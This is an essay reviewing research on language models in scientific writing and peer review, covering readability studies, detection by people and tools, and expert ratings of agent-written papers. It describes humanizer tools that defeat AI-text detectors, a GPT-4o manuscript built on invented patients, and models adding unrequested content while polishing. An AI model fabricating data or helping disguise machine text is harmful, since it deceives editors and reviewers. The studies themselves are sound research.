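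In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the effect of an AI writing tool that the same website introduced. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Employers gave more weight to applicants' past ratings instead, which is bad for newcomers. A reviewer who doesn't know the authors' names can't fall back on their track record in this way.

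### Complex wording and publication

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for a similar change in research papers. They used 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, and SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

Hardly any authors said whether they had used a language model, so the team inferred it from the abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two sets. If a later abstract's word frequencies were closer to those of the rewritten set, they counted it as AI-assisted. They treated an author as a user of language models from the first such abstract onwards. Depending on the server, these authors then posted 36% to 60% more papers than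 similar authors who showed no sign of using a language model. The gain reached 89% on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that writing in English had been slowing many of them down.

To test whether writing was related to quality, the team measured the length of words and sentences in about 264,000 preprints from 2023 onwards, and checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published each one by June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published. AI-assisted papers had more complex writing on average, but the most complex of them were the least likely to be published. The team found the same pattern on all three servers, and also when they counted promotional words, or clauses built on "-ing" verbs, instead of measuring complexity.

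Publication within 18 months is a crude test of quality because a good paper in a slow field can easily fail it. So the team repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference, using the scores in about 28,000 referee reports. The link reversed there too, so slow journals probably did not produce the result, though reviewers' scores are also an imperfect measure of quality.

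Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak contributions. But among AI-assisted papers, complex language may mostly reflect how little of the text the author wrote or revised. Asking a model to fix three sentences makes an abstract slightly more complex, while generating the whole paper makes it much more complex. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Authors chose whether to use a model, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected publication. The method also misses people who heavily edit a model's text. They may well be the more careful ones, so the AI-assisted group probably looks worse than it should.

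The data also end in June 2024, before models could reason at length or carry out research. The team expects later models to have larger effects, and says future studies will need to check whether the effects it found have grown or reversed.

The link between complex prose and research quality is reversed in AI-assisted papers, so reviewers who knew which papers those were could count complex prose against them and in favour of the rest. Reviewers who don't know see both kinds mixed together, and the two tendencies partly cancel. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on authors' reputations and institutions, as employers did on Freelancer.com. That would hurt many of the second-language writers whom the models had just helped.

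### What one journal's editors did

Preprints show little about what happens inside a journal. For *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the records of *Organization Science*, a management journal they help to edit. Their task force examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran every abstract through the text detector Pangram, which scores text from 0% (human) to 100% (AI). They report only averages over many papers, so the detector's occasional mistakes matter less than they would in a decision about one author. A check of the full texts of 230 papers suggested that an abstract's score was a fair guide to the rest of the manuscript, though with considerable variation.

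Submissions rose by 42% from the two years up to November 2023 to the two years after. The number with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more AI writing account for the whole increase. The editors treated papers very differently depending on how much of the writing seemed to be AI-generated. The figures below cover the 4,715 papers that arrived after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

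| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with a little AI writing did at least as well as papers with none. Editors desk-rejected 62% of papers that scored above 30% and 43% of those that scored below. The 3.2% in the bottom row will probably rise somewhat, because about a third of the high-scoring papers that went to reviewers had not yet been rejected or invited to revise when the task force counted, but it is unlikely to get near 12%.

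Editors do not seem to have rejected these papers mainly for being hard to read. Abstracts that were one standard deviation easier to read were desk-rejected only two or three percentage points less often. At the same level of readability, fully AI-written papers had a desk-rejection rate 27 points higher than fully human-written ones. Part of that gap reflects who the authors were. Teams working entirely at institutions in non-English-speaking countries had a rate about 32 points higher than other teams, and AI writing did not narrow that difference. Allowing for this reduces the gap between AI and human writing to 19 points.

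Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors were responding to weak research and probably didn't recognise the writing as a machine's. That may be true of 2023, but by 2025 many academics believed they knew what ChatGPT sounded like, and editors who disliked the style would have produced similar figures.

For policy, the most important comparison is between papers by the same author. When the task force compared authors' papers that had a lot of AI writing with their papers that had little, the AI score no longer had a statistically significant effect on the decision. Readability still did, and papers that were easier to read did better. So the high rejection rate seems to come largely from which authors rely on AI, and much less from what AI does to a given author's paper. This comparison uses only authors who submitted more than once, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The task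 force also points out that authors may use AI more for their weaker papers, and that knowing who the author is may influence editors.

An editor deciding what to read first may not care whether AI makes papers weaker or is just used more often for weak papers, since a high AI score goes with a weak paper either way. But anyone who wants to ban AI writing should care, because if the same authors would have written equally weak papers by hand, a ban would reduce the number of papers without improving them.

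The task force also asked why authors send so many papers. Business schools often reward publication in journals on a list that the University of Texas at Dallas introduced in 2005, and *Organization Science* is on it. The team identified schools whose output in the listed journals had grown unusually fast after 2005, which it took as a sign that they rewarded such papers. It paired 48 of these schools with 48 others that had published about as much before the list existed. After ChatGPT appeared, each fast-growing school sent about 0.1 more papers a month than its counterpart, or roughly one more a year. The increase was entirely in papers with some AI writing. Leaving out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong reduced the difference by about a third.

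This supports the task force's view that career incentives help to drive the surge in submissions, but it is weaker evidence that they drive bad papers. About 60% of the extra submissions scored between 15% and 30%, the range in which papers fared as well as human-written ones. The increase in papers scoring over 70% was small, and without the Chinese schools it could have been due to chance. The team also calls its measure of incentives noisy.

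To handle the additional papers, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. Reviewers had also started using AI, and by early 2026 over 30% of reviews showed some sign of it. Compared with other reviews of the same manuscript, the AI-written ones were harder to read and contained more about theory and less about data. They had no detectable effect on whether the paper was rejected, perhaps because editors ignored them.

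### The same score, read in opposite ways

Gartenberg and colleagues report that writing quality at the journal has fallen sharply since 2022. Kusumegi and colleagues report that language models produce the kind of complex writing that used to accompany good research. Both teams relied on the same formula, called Flesch Reading Ease. Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, gives it in rounded form:

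score = 207 − 1.02 × (words per sentence) − 0.85 × (syllables per 100 words)

A high score means the text is easy to read. The sentence "The drug did not help patients who also had diabetes" has ten words and 15 syllables, and scores about 69. "The pharmacological intervention demonstrated no efficacy among individuals with comorbid diabetes" has only one more word but 35 syllables, and scores about −75.

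Gartenberg and colleagues treat a high score as good writing. Kusumegi and colleagues reverse the score's sign and call the result complexity, which they treat as a traditional mark of merit. So when language models filled abstracts with longer words, the first team saw the change as worse prose, while the second saw it as authors acquiring a sign of quality they hadn't earned.

Their results for human writing also differ. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with harder prose were more likely to be published. At *Organization Science*, submissions with easier prose were desk-rejected slightly less often. Both results can be right, since the papers came from different fields and the studies measured different outcomes. But we can't assume that a Flesch score that indicates good writing in one field also does so in another.

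Neither team measured polish itself. Both sentences about diabetes are fluent and free of mistakes, and the easy one would still score 69 if someone shuffled its words into nonsense. A manuscript can therefore become more polished and harder to read at the same time, and language models seem to have this effect. In the experiments in *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), several models edited abstracts by Chinese authors and consistently made the vocabulary more sophisticated and the sentence structure simpler. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that whole papers by language models had shorter sentences than papers by people (9.3 words against 11.8), but a formula similar to Flesch's rated them almost two school grades harder because their words were longer.

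Other measures of writing disagree just as badly. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that the average Flesch readability score of NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 in 1987 to 13 in 2024, a decline that began long before ChatGPT. They also had six language models rate the readability of the same abstracts, and those ratings stayed roughly level until 2022, then rose. When Gartenberg and colleagues' own paper was peer reviewed, nearly every referee questioned whether they were really measuring writing quality.

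The reviewer who complained that everything now reads nicely could therefore also be right about *Organization Science*. Its abstracts now have longer words, more jargon and more nouns made from verbs, but also less hedging and fewer passive sentences. None of the figures shows that they have become clumsier.

### Changing the wording and keeping the research

Correlations cannot show whether reviewers are swayed by prose or notice that good researchers write well. To find out, an experimenter has to change the wording, keep the research the same and see whether the verdict changes.

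Armstrong did this after reading about a hoax in which an actor, introduced as "Dr. Fox", lectured to psychiatrists, social workers and educators on a subject he knew nothing about. His lecture was full of double talk and contradictions, but the audiences found it clear and stimulating. Armstrong suspected that obscure writing impresses academics in the same way. He took the concluding sections of four management papers, rewrote each in plainer language, and also wrote harder-to-read versions of two of them. He asked 32 faculty members to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

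The plain version scored lowest for all four papers. For one paper the gap was large, 2.9 against 4.6 for the original, and for another it was only 3.5 against 3.6. Two of the papers also had a difficult version, which scored slightly below the original in both cases, although people often cite the study as evidence that obscure writing helps. The faculty members may have disliked prose that was far simpler than anything in their journals, or Armstrong may have lost something when he simplified it. It is hard to conclude more from four passages and 32 readers.

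A later result from the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer fits badly with Armstrong's theory. In three experiments, he found that needlessly complex wording made readers think the author less intelligent, according to Quillette's *stupid is as stupid writes* (2018).

The best experiment on whole papers is by Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*. They collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native speakers of English. Two professional editors worked on each paper for a total of about six hours. The editors were not economists and were told to leave the content alone, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed. Thirty economists each judged five original papers and five edited ones, without knowing that any had been edited. None saw both versions of the same paper.

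The economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations better overall. They also estimated that they would be 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference, up from about 59% for the originals. The students' research was the same in both versions. The estimated chance of desk rejection fell by five points, but that could have been luck. Papers that were originally badly written seemed to gain the most, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

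The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper. These conditions are reasonably similar to those of an editor deciding on a desk rejection or a conference committee screening many introductions. A reviewer who spends a day on a paper has a better chance of judging the research separately from the writing, but the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers do.

The New Zealand experiment also tested more than polish. The editors reorganised introductions so that readers could find the main result, and they replaced long words with short ones. By a readability formula much like Flesch's, the introductions became about half a school grade easier. Language models usually make text harder to read by that measure. The economists may have given higher ratings to papers they could understand in four minutes, and a model that only makes the wording smoother and grander might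 not have raised ratings as much. *Style over Substance?* reports a comparable test on AI reviewers, but repeating the experiment with language models as the editors and people as the judges would be more useful here.

If the effect does carry over, cheap editing is partly good news, because badly written papers had been losing marks for a reason unrelated to the research. The hospital team would no longer lose a place at a conference because of its English. The student with the image classifier would gain little, because the student already wrote clearly.

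Reviewers may also have adjusted since those economists read their papers in 2021. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) examined 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 submissions to ICLR between 2018 and 2025. Zheng counted the long general-purpose words in each abstract, excluding technical terms. In 2018, submissions whose abstracts were one standard deviation above average on this count scored 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025 the advantage had disappeared (−0.015).

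Either the reviewers or the papers could have changed. To separate the two, Zheng used an existing set of AI reviews covering all eight years of papers, generated in early 2025 with one family of models and one set of instructions. The AI reviewer's standards could not have shifted between the 2018 and 2025 papers, and its reward for long words stayed at about 0.08 throughout. Zheng concludes that human reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary once it became easy to produce, as signalling theory predicts.

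Zheng's figures don't establish that human reviewers' taste in prose changed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers written with AI assistance, complex wording had come to accompany weaker papers. Human reviewers could have given those papers low scores because they noticed the weak research, while an AI reviewer that missed it kept scoring as before. Zheng's figures would look the same whether or not the human reviewers' taste had changed. The figures also come from abstracts alone, although the reviewers had the whole paper.

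Human reviewers still responded to some aspects of style. They continued to give higher scores to abstracts whose sentences varied in length, a feature that has become slightly less common in submissions since 2023.

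## Can reviewers tell that a machine wrote a paper?

In blind tests, most reviewers do little better than guessing when they try to recognise a language model's prose, though many believe they can. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, October 2026) reported a test on eight urologists, seven of them still in specialist training. The researchers removed the titles, authors and journal names from 15 recent urology papers and gave the text to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash at their ordinary consumer settings. Each model wrote a new abstract for each paper, which made 60 abstracts including the published ones. The urologists read all 60 and said whether a person or an AI had written each one.

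The urologists correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. These figures have to be read together, because someone who always answered "human" would get every human abstract right. The urologists answered "AI" for 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 37.6% of the human ones, so they could tell the two apart, but only slightly.

The result also depended on which model wrote the abstract. The urologists called 56.8% of GPT's abstracts AI-written, 50.9% of Gemini's and 40.0% of Claude's, which is close to the 37.6% for human abstracts. GPT's abstracts contained about 66 numbers each, roughly twice as many as those from any other source, and Hack and colleagues suggest that this made them look mechanical. If so, an author could remove this clue by asking the model for fewer numbers.

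The urologists' confidence didn't indicate whether they were right. At the second-highest level of confidence, which they chose most often, they were right half the time. Their agreement with each other was −0.009 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so an editor couldn't check one reviewer's suspicion by asking another. Most of their comments mentioned generic wording and a lack of concrete clinical detail, which are also common faults in abstracts written by people.

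With only eight readers, these percentages are rough. The published abstracts date from 2025 and 2026, so a language model may have edited some of them, and a urologist who noticed this and called the abstract machine-written would have been marked wrong.

### What a reviewer's suspicion is worth

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which AI wrote 200, and its reviewers do as well as the urologists.

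- They flag 49.3% of the 200 AI-written papers, or about 99.
- They flag 37.6% of the 800 human-written papers, or about 301.
- The chance that a flagged paper is AI-written is 99 / (99 + 301), or about 25%.

The editor already knew that 20% of submissions were AI-written. A reviewer's suspicion raises the chance that a paper is AI-written to only 25%, so three out of four suspected authors wrote their own papers. Reviewers miss another 101 AI-written papers.

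If AI wrote half the submissions, the same reviewers would be correct on 57% of the papers they flagged, without being any more skilled. The true share depends on what counts as AI-written. By February 2026, most submissions to *Organization Science* used AI in the writing to some degree, according to Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026). But only about a tenth of the papers in the previous section's table had an AI score above 70%.

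Wrong suspicions can harm authors even without an accusation. *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content* (Silva, Khera and colleagues, 2024) describes an essay contest held by the medical journal *Stroke*, with 22 essays by people and 12 by language models. The 38 reviewers, experienced members of the editorial board, correctly identified whether a person or AI had written an essay only half the time. They were more likely to attribute an essay to AI if they found it persuasive, and less likely to name an essay the best on its topic if they thought AI had written it. At the urologists' rates, reviewers who mark down every paper they suspect would mostly mark down papers by people, perhaps including some of the more persuasive writers.

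### Other fields and earlier models

A study of ear, nose and throat specialists used nearly the same design as the urology study, with 20 clinicians and four models. As Hack and colleagues summarise it, overall accuracy was 44.7%, and this time the readers were more likely to mistake human abstracts for AI than the reverse. Claude was again among the hardest models to recognise, and Grok was by far the easiest. Hack and colleagues call this independent support, but Hack also led that study, so any weakness in the design probably affects both. They also cite a study at a national cardiology congress, where AI-written abstracts received much the same blind ratings as human ones. That study compared ratings, so it doesn't show whether the raters could have recognised the AI abstracts.

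Early results varied widely. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, eight experts correctly identified whether a person or ChatGPT wrote 84% to 100% of the abstracts, depending on the format. But in *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024), eight spine specialists were right only 54% of the time on abstracts from mid-2023 models, so even some early models were hard to recognise.

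In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people can't reliably recognise AI content. Average accuracy was 58% for manuscripts, essays and application statements. "No better than chance" is slightly too strong a summary, because many of the studies had fewer than 25 readers and Ramos treated the number of readers as the sample size, so a modest ability like the urologists' would usually look like guessing. In one clear exception, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy course identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements.

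Most of the evidence comes from medicine, but computer scientists may not do much better. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which reviewers in human-computer interaction were also close to chance at judging whether a machine had written an abstract.

### Whole papers

In a study that Ramos includes, 20 oral and facial surgeons identified the author type correctly only 54% of the time, even though they read manuscripts of about 2,500 words. Manuscripts of that length offer more clues than an abstract and are closer to what a reviewer normally sees.

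*Artificial Intelligence as Author* (Sharma, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Öztürk and colleagues tested reviewers on an entirely fabricated study. GPT-4o invented nearly 1,000 patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, analysed their data and wrote a manuscript of about 1,500 words. Fourteen experienced reviewers read it, knowing that it might be AI-generated, and 11 didn't recognise that it was. The three who did mentioned template-like phrases, a superficial discussion, repetition and oddly formatted statistics. Acting as editors, two of the 14 accepted the manuscript at once, six sent it to review and six rejected it.

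The reviewers saw only one manuscript and no human-written paper for comparison, so we can't tell how often the three who correctly identified it would have mistaken a person's paper for a machine's. The warning may also have made all 14 more alert than reviewers normally are.

### People who write with language models

Some people are much better than others at spotting machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words. People had written half of the articles, and language models had written the rest from the same titles. Four freelancers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, felt confident but did hardly better than guessing, flagging 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones. Five who often used them for writing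 flagged 93% of the AI articles and only about 3% of the human ones, without any training.

If reviewers did as well with papers, they would flag 185 of the 200 AI-written submissions in the example above and 27 of the 800 human-written ones. A flag would be right 87% of the time.

The frequent users looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The other four suspected a machine whenever they saw a fancy word or a neutral tone. They also took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

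A majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong about only one of 300 articles across five batches, even though the researchers had paraphrased or disguised some of them. Individually, the users were less reliable. One caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none when the researchers instructed o1-pro to sound human. Another, who had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human articles for machine-written ones in the batch that included Claude's.

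It is unclear how well this skill would carry over to research papers. In the *Stroke* contest, reviewers with more experience of language models were more accurate, which is encouraging. But the freelancers compared AI text with human text, and many scientific papers mix the two. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 passages from pre-ChatGPT papers on language processing. The polished text had the longer words described in the previous section, and papers published after ChatGPT's release show similar changes, with "utilize" gaining on "use" and "subsequently" on "then". A reader who looks for such words will suspect authors who only asked a model to improve their English. Authors may also pick up the words from reading AI text.

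Twenty experts compared a sample of the polished passages with the originals and found the polished ones clearer and more exciting overall, so authors have good reason to keep polishing. Many of the experts still disliked the idea of using language models.

### How text detectors work, and their error rates

Text detectors use two main methods. The first measures how predictable the text is, using a language model to estimate how likely each word was given the words before it. Language models tend to choose likely words when they generate text, so predictable text looks machine-written. The second method trains a classifier to distinguish human texts from AI-written counterparts, using a large collection of both. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero work this way, and both can label a text as AI, mixed or human.

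In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on peer reviews, which resemble papers in vocabulary but are much shorter. The human reviews came from conferences held in 2017 or earlier, so no language model could have helped. The team had models polish these reviews, expand their main points into new ones, or write reviews from just the paper and the conference's guidelines. The table shows how often each detector labeled text from a varied set of models and prompts "AI". Fast-DetectGPT is a free detector that measures how predictable a text is.

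| Who wrote the review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| A person, with a model polishing the text | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| A model, from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| A model, from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |

The commercial detectors were far more accurate than the urologists. If all 800 human authors in the example had polished their papers with a model, Pangram, at its measured rates, would flag 194 AI-written papers and 25 human ones, so 89% of its flags would be correct. If none of the 800 had used a model, nearly every flag would be correct. However, Pangram may have trained on some of these old reviews, in which case its perfect score on human text overstates its accuracy.

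Schuklenk worried that detectors wrongly flag second-language writers. ZeroGPT flagged 13 of the 60 human-written abstracts in Kim and colleagues' 2023 test, but Pangram's zero in the table suggests that the best detectors now rarely flag human prose. People who have a model polish or translate their work are at greater risk. Saha and colleagues found similar error rates for translated and polished reviews. Second-language authors have the most reason to use this help, so Schuklenk's worry still applies to them, but because of the model's help rather than their own prose.

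Dishonest authors can disguise machine text with tools called humanizers, which paraphrase it to avoid detection. On an easier set of reviews, one such tool cut the share of AI-written reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" from 100% to 45%, although Pangram labelled another 48% "mixed". Fast-DetectGPT caught none of the disguised reviews. The tool also raised the share of human-written, polished reviews that GPTZero labelled "AI" from 3% to 66%, so honest people who use it could be wrongly flagged.

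Detectors can also fail on models they weren't trained on. Saha and colleagues trained their own classifiers on reviews from several models, leaving one model out each time. A classifier based on features such as vocabulary and readability caught 99% of the fully AI-written reviews when it had trained on all the models, but only 45% of those by Llama 3.1 when it hadn't trained on that model's reviews. A stronger classifier that hadn't trained on Qwen still caught every review Qwen wrote in full, but it also flagged 11.5% of the human reviews that Qwen had polished. A conference can't know which models its authors will use, so a detector's past accuracy may not last.

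These error rates don't apply directly to whole papers. Pangram splits a long document into short passages, called windows, and classifies each one. NeurIPS used it to screen position papers, looking for those with a large share of flagged windows. If errors in different windows were unrelated, a paper that a model had merely polished would almost never have 50% of its windows flagged. But if an author's style causes an error in one window, it may well cause one in the next. Saha and colleagues say they can't determine from their short texts how often that happens.

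### Polishing and writing look alike

Between polished papers and agent-written ones are many in which a person did the thinking and a model wrote the sentences. To see whether anyone could separate them, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, took the introductions of 30 articles on medical simulation that predated ChatGPT and used GPT-4o to make four new versions of each. They gave all five versions to three free detectors, which estimated how much of the text was AI-written. The average scores were:

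| Version of the introduction | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 6.5% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Lightly edited by the model | 20.2% | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| Heavily edited by the model | 43.1% | 45.1% | 11.5% |
| Model wrote it from the author's points | 89.9% | 85.6% | 62.5% |
| Model wrote it from the title alone | 92.5% | 92.4% | 50.0% |

The bottom two rows matter most for judging research. In one case the authors supplied all the main ideas, and in the other they supplied only a title. Two detectors scored these almost the same, and Grammarly gave the higher score to the version with human ideas. This is expected because detectors examine wording, which the model chose in both cases. If the hospital team from the opening section had a model turn rough notes on its sink drain discovery into prose, the paper would look like an agent's. An agent's paper could also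 look human if someone rewrote it by hand.

Five researchers in the field also tried to sort the introductions into the five categories. They were right 19% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Sometimes the author doesn't know how much the model contributed. Saha and colleagues found that models asked to polish a review occasionally added new criticisms. This happened more often when the person attached the paper, set a generous word limit or didn't ask the model to keep the content unchanged. An author who polishes a discussion section the same way could submit an argument that nobody on the team has considered, and sincerely declare that AI only helped with the language.

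### How often authors disclose AI use

Editors would not have to guess if authors said how they had used AI, but very few do. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI in January 2025, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. It also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, when, by the paper's estimate, about 40 papers still showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

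Journal policies on AI writing don't seem to have had much effect. AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. But the researchers didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too recent to affect the published papers.

The 0.1% figure probably makes authors look more secretive than they are, because He and Bu looked only in the methods and acknowledgments sections. Some journals collect declarations in a cover letter or an online form that readers never see, and some don't require authors to declare language editing. The 40-to-1 estimate is rough too, because its method measures AI text across large groups of papers and can't distinguish polishing from writing.

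More authors disclose AI use when a journal asks them directly. The JAMA Network's 13 medical journals ask everyone who submits, and *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, counts the answers for 82,829 manuscripts. Between September 2023 and May 2025, authors declared some use for 2.7% of manuscripts, and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. Half of those who declared AI use said it was for language and editing, and only 8% said AI had drafted content. Perlis and colleagues think many other authors used AI without declaring it.

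Authors may fear that an honest answer will count against them. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports this as a possible explanation for He and Bu's result. The *Stroke* reviewers' bias suggests that the fear is reasonable.

### From "machine-written" to "shallow"

A reviewer who correctly spots machine prose may still learn little about the research. All 45 AI abstracts in the urology study described real studies from journals such as *European Urology* and *The Lancet Oncology*, so a urologist who recognised one as machine-written would have had no good reason to dismiss the research as shallow. The urologists rated Claude's and Gemini's abstracts about as high in quality as the published ones. GPT's scored a little lower, 3.21 against 3.52 out of 5, and credibility ratings didn't differ noticeably.

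The cardiac-arrest manuscript was also machine-written, but its patients didn't exist, so recognising the prose would have been a useful warning. But a reviewer can't tell from the prose alone whether a paper is like the urology abstracts or like this one.

Machine-written papers are more likely to be shallow when the model also does the thinking. In *Blinded by the Bot* (Hack, Attal and colleagues, 2026), GPT wrote complete review articles on ear, nose and throat medicine. They were fluent, but their analysis was significantly shallower than in articles by people, and their citations were less reliable. The result may not hold for the better models released since, or for papers reporting new experiments, because review articles summarise existing research. *Organization Science* also rejected heavily AI-written submissions more often, though mostly because of which authors relied on AI.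 An editor who knows nothing else about two papers can therefore reasonably expect less of the one a machine wrote. Once reviewers have examined a paper's question, methods and results, they have much better evidence of its depth.

A reliable flag would give an editor good reason to ask how the authors used AI, check that the references exist and request the data or code. If the authors had declared that they used no AI, it would also show that the declaration was false. It would be enough to reject a paper in the NeurIPS position-paper track, where the rule is about who wrote the text, but not under a rule against research by agents, because the authors may have done all the research themselves.

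No detector is accurate enough to replace that inquiry. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) reports that the US Office of Research Integrity advised in August that a detector's result should not be the sole basis for finding misconduct. Editors also have to check references and data in papers that raise no suspicion, since one of them may well be a fabricated study that someone has run through a humanizer.

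## How agent-written papers have fared with expert readers

A reviewer who can't recognise a machine's prose may still recognise shallow research. If experts give agent-written papers low marks, we know that they see some weakness, but not what they miss. Finding that out requires knowing more about a paper than its reviewers did. Researchers have learned more by carrying out a paper's idea, tracing where it came from and reading the code.

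### Papers judged on merit

In the best-known blind test, Lu and colleagues submitted three manuscripts by The AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organisers' consent. The workshop was about the limits of deep learning and welcomed ideas that had failed. The team picked the most promising outputs, checking that the topic fitted, the code did what the idea required and the formatting was correct, but nobody edited the manuscripts. The reviewers knew that a machine had produced some of the workshop's 43 papers, but not which ones.

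One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned. The other two would not have been accepted.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. Three papers of ordinary quality would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, so the one acceptance is weak evidence that they were good. They would also have had a 22% chance of no more than one, so the two rejections don't prove that the papers were worse than usual. The team's researchers reviewed all three manuscripts themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. The test also couldn't show whether reviewers would notice faulty code, because the team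 had already removed papers with that problem.

Three chosen papers can't show what a system usually produces. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers all 166 machine-learning papers that the FARS system finished in its first public run, at a cost of about $1,120 each. The team suggested nine topics, but the system could choose others, and 94 of the papers went beyond them. Fifty-five volunteers, from a panel made up mostly of doctoral students, wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. They gave separate marks from 1 to 4 for three qualities:

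| Quality | Average mark | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 2.46 | 0.45 |
| Soundness | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| Contribution | 2.00 | 0.74 |

Reviewers gave each paper an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average rating was 3.17. About 18% of ratings were 6, and none were higher. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two averaged 6.

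These reviewers evidently did not let good presentation make up for a weak contribution. But they knew that a machine had written every paper, and they could see the code and logs and had instructions to check the claims against them. An ordinary reviewer has none of these advantages. The marks may also have been higher because reviewers had instructions not to penalise short papers, and because two of the system's makers are listed as reviewers. The study included no human-written papers for comparison, and reviewers may well mark those higher for presentation than for contribution too.

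Tang and colleagues used a language model to sort the reviewers' comments by topic. Reviewers criticized the experiments in 93% of reviews, including every review that gave a 6. The most common complaints were that a paper used too few datasets and that its result might not hold elsewhere (47% each). About a third of reviews asked for more ablations, 30% said the paper had compared its method with weak alternatives, and a fifth said the gains were marginal. Reviewers praised a paper's novelty in 54% of the reviews that gave a 6, but in only 22% of those that gave a 0 or a 2.

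One of the better-received papers changed a single cost formula in an existing method for compressing language models. Accuracy rose modestly, and another measure of quality got worse. The contribution is similar to the student's image classifier from the opening section, but two of the three reviewers gave this paper a 6. Reviewers liked the clean test and the candid analysis of why the gain was small, which the student's paper lacked. A routine idea can apparently earn a respectable mark if the paper explains the result honestly.

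FARS probably writes better papers than The AI Scientist did. Tang and colleagues had the same AI reviewer rate both systems' papers, and FARS averaged 5.00 while The AI Scientist averaged 2.29. The AI reviewer gave FARS much higher scores than people did, so the difference between the two systems is more informative than either score.

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, required an AI as the first author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three AI reviewers scored all 253 complete submissions. Human experts read only the 79 that averaged at least 4 out of 6, so their opinion of the other 174 is unknown. The organisers accepted 48 papers. An economics professor called one paper, a simulation of a job market, "really interesting". Another expert suspected that a paper reported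 only its favourable results, although one of the AI reviewers had called it groundbreaking and "technically flawless". The human reviewers also found some of the research technically correct but uncreative.

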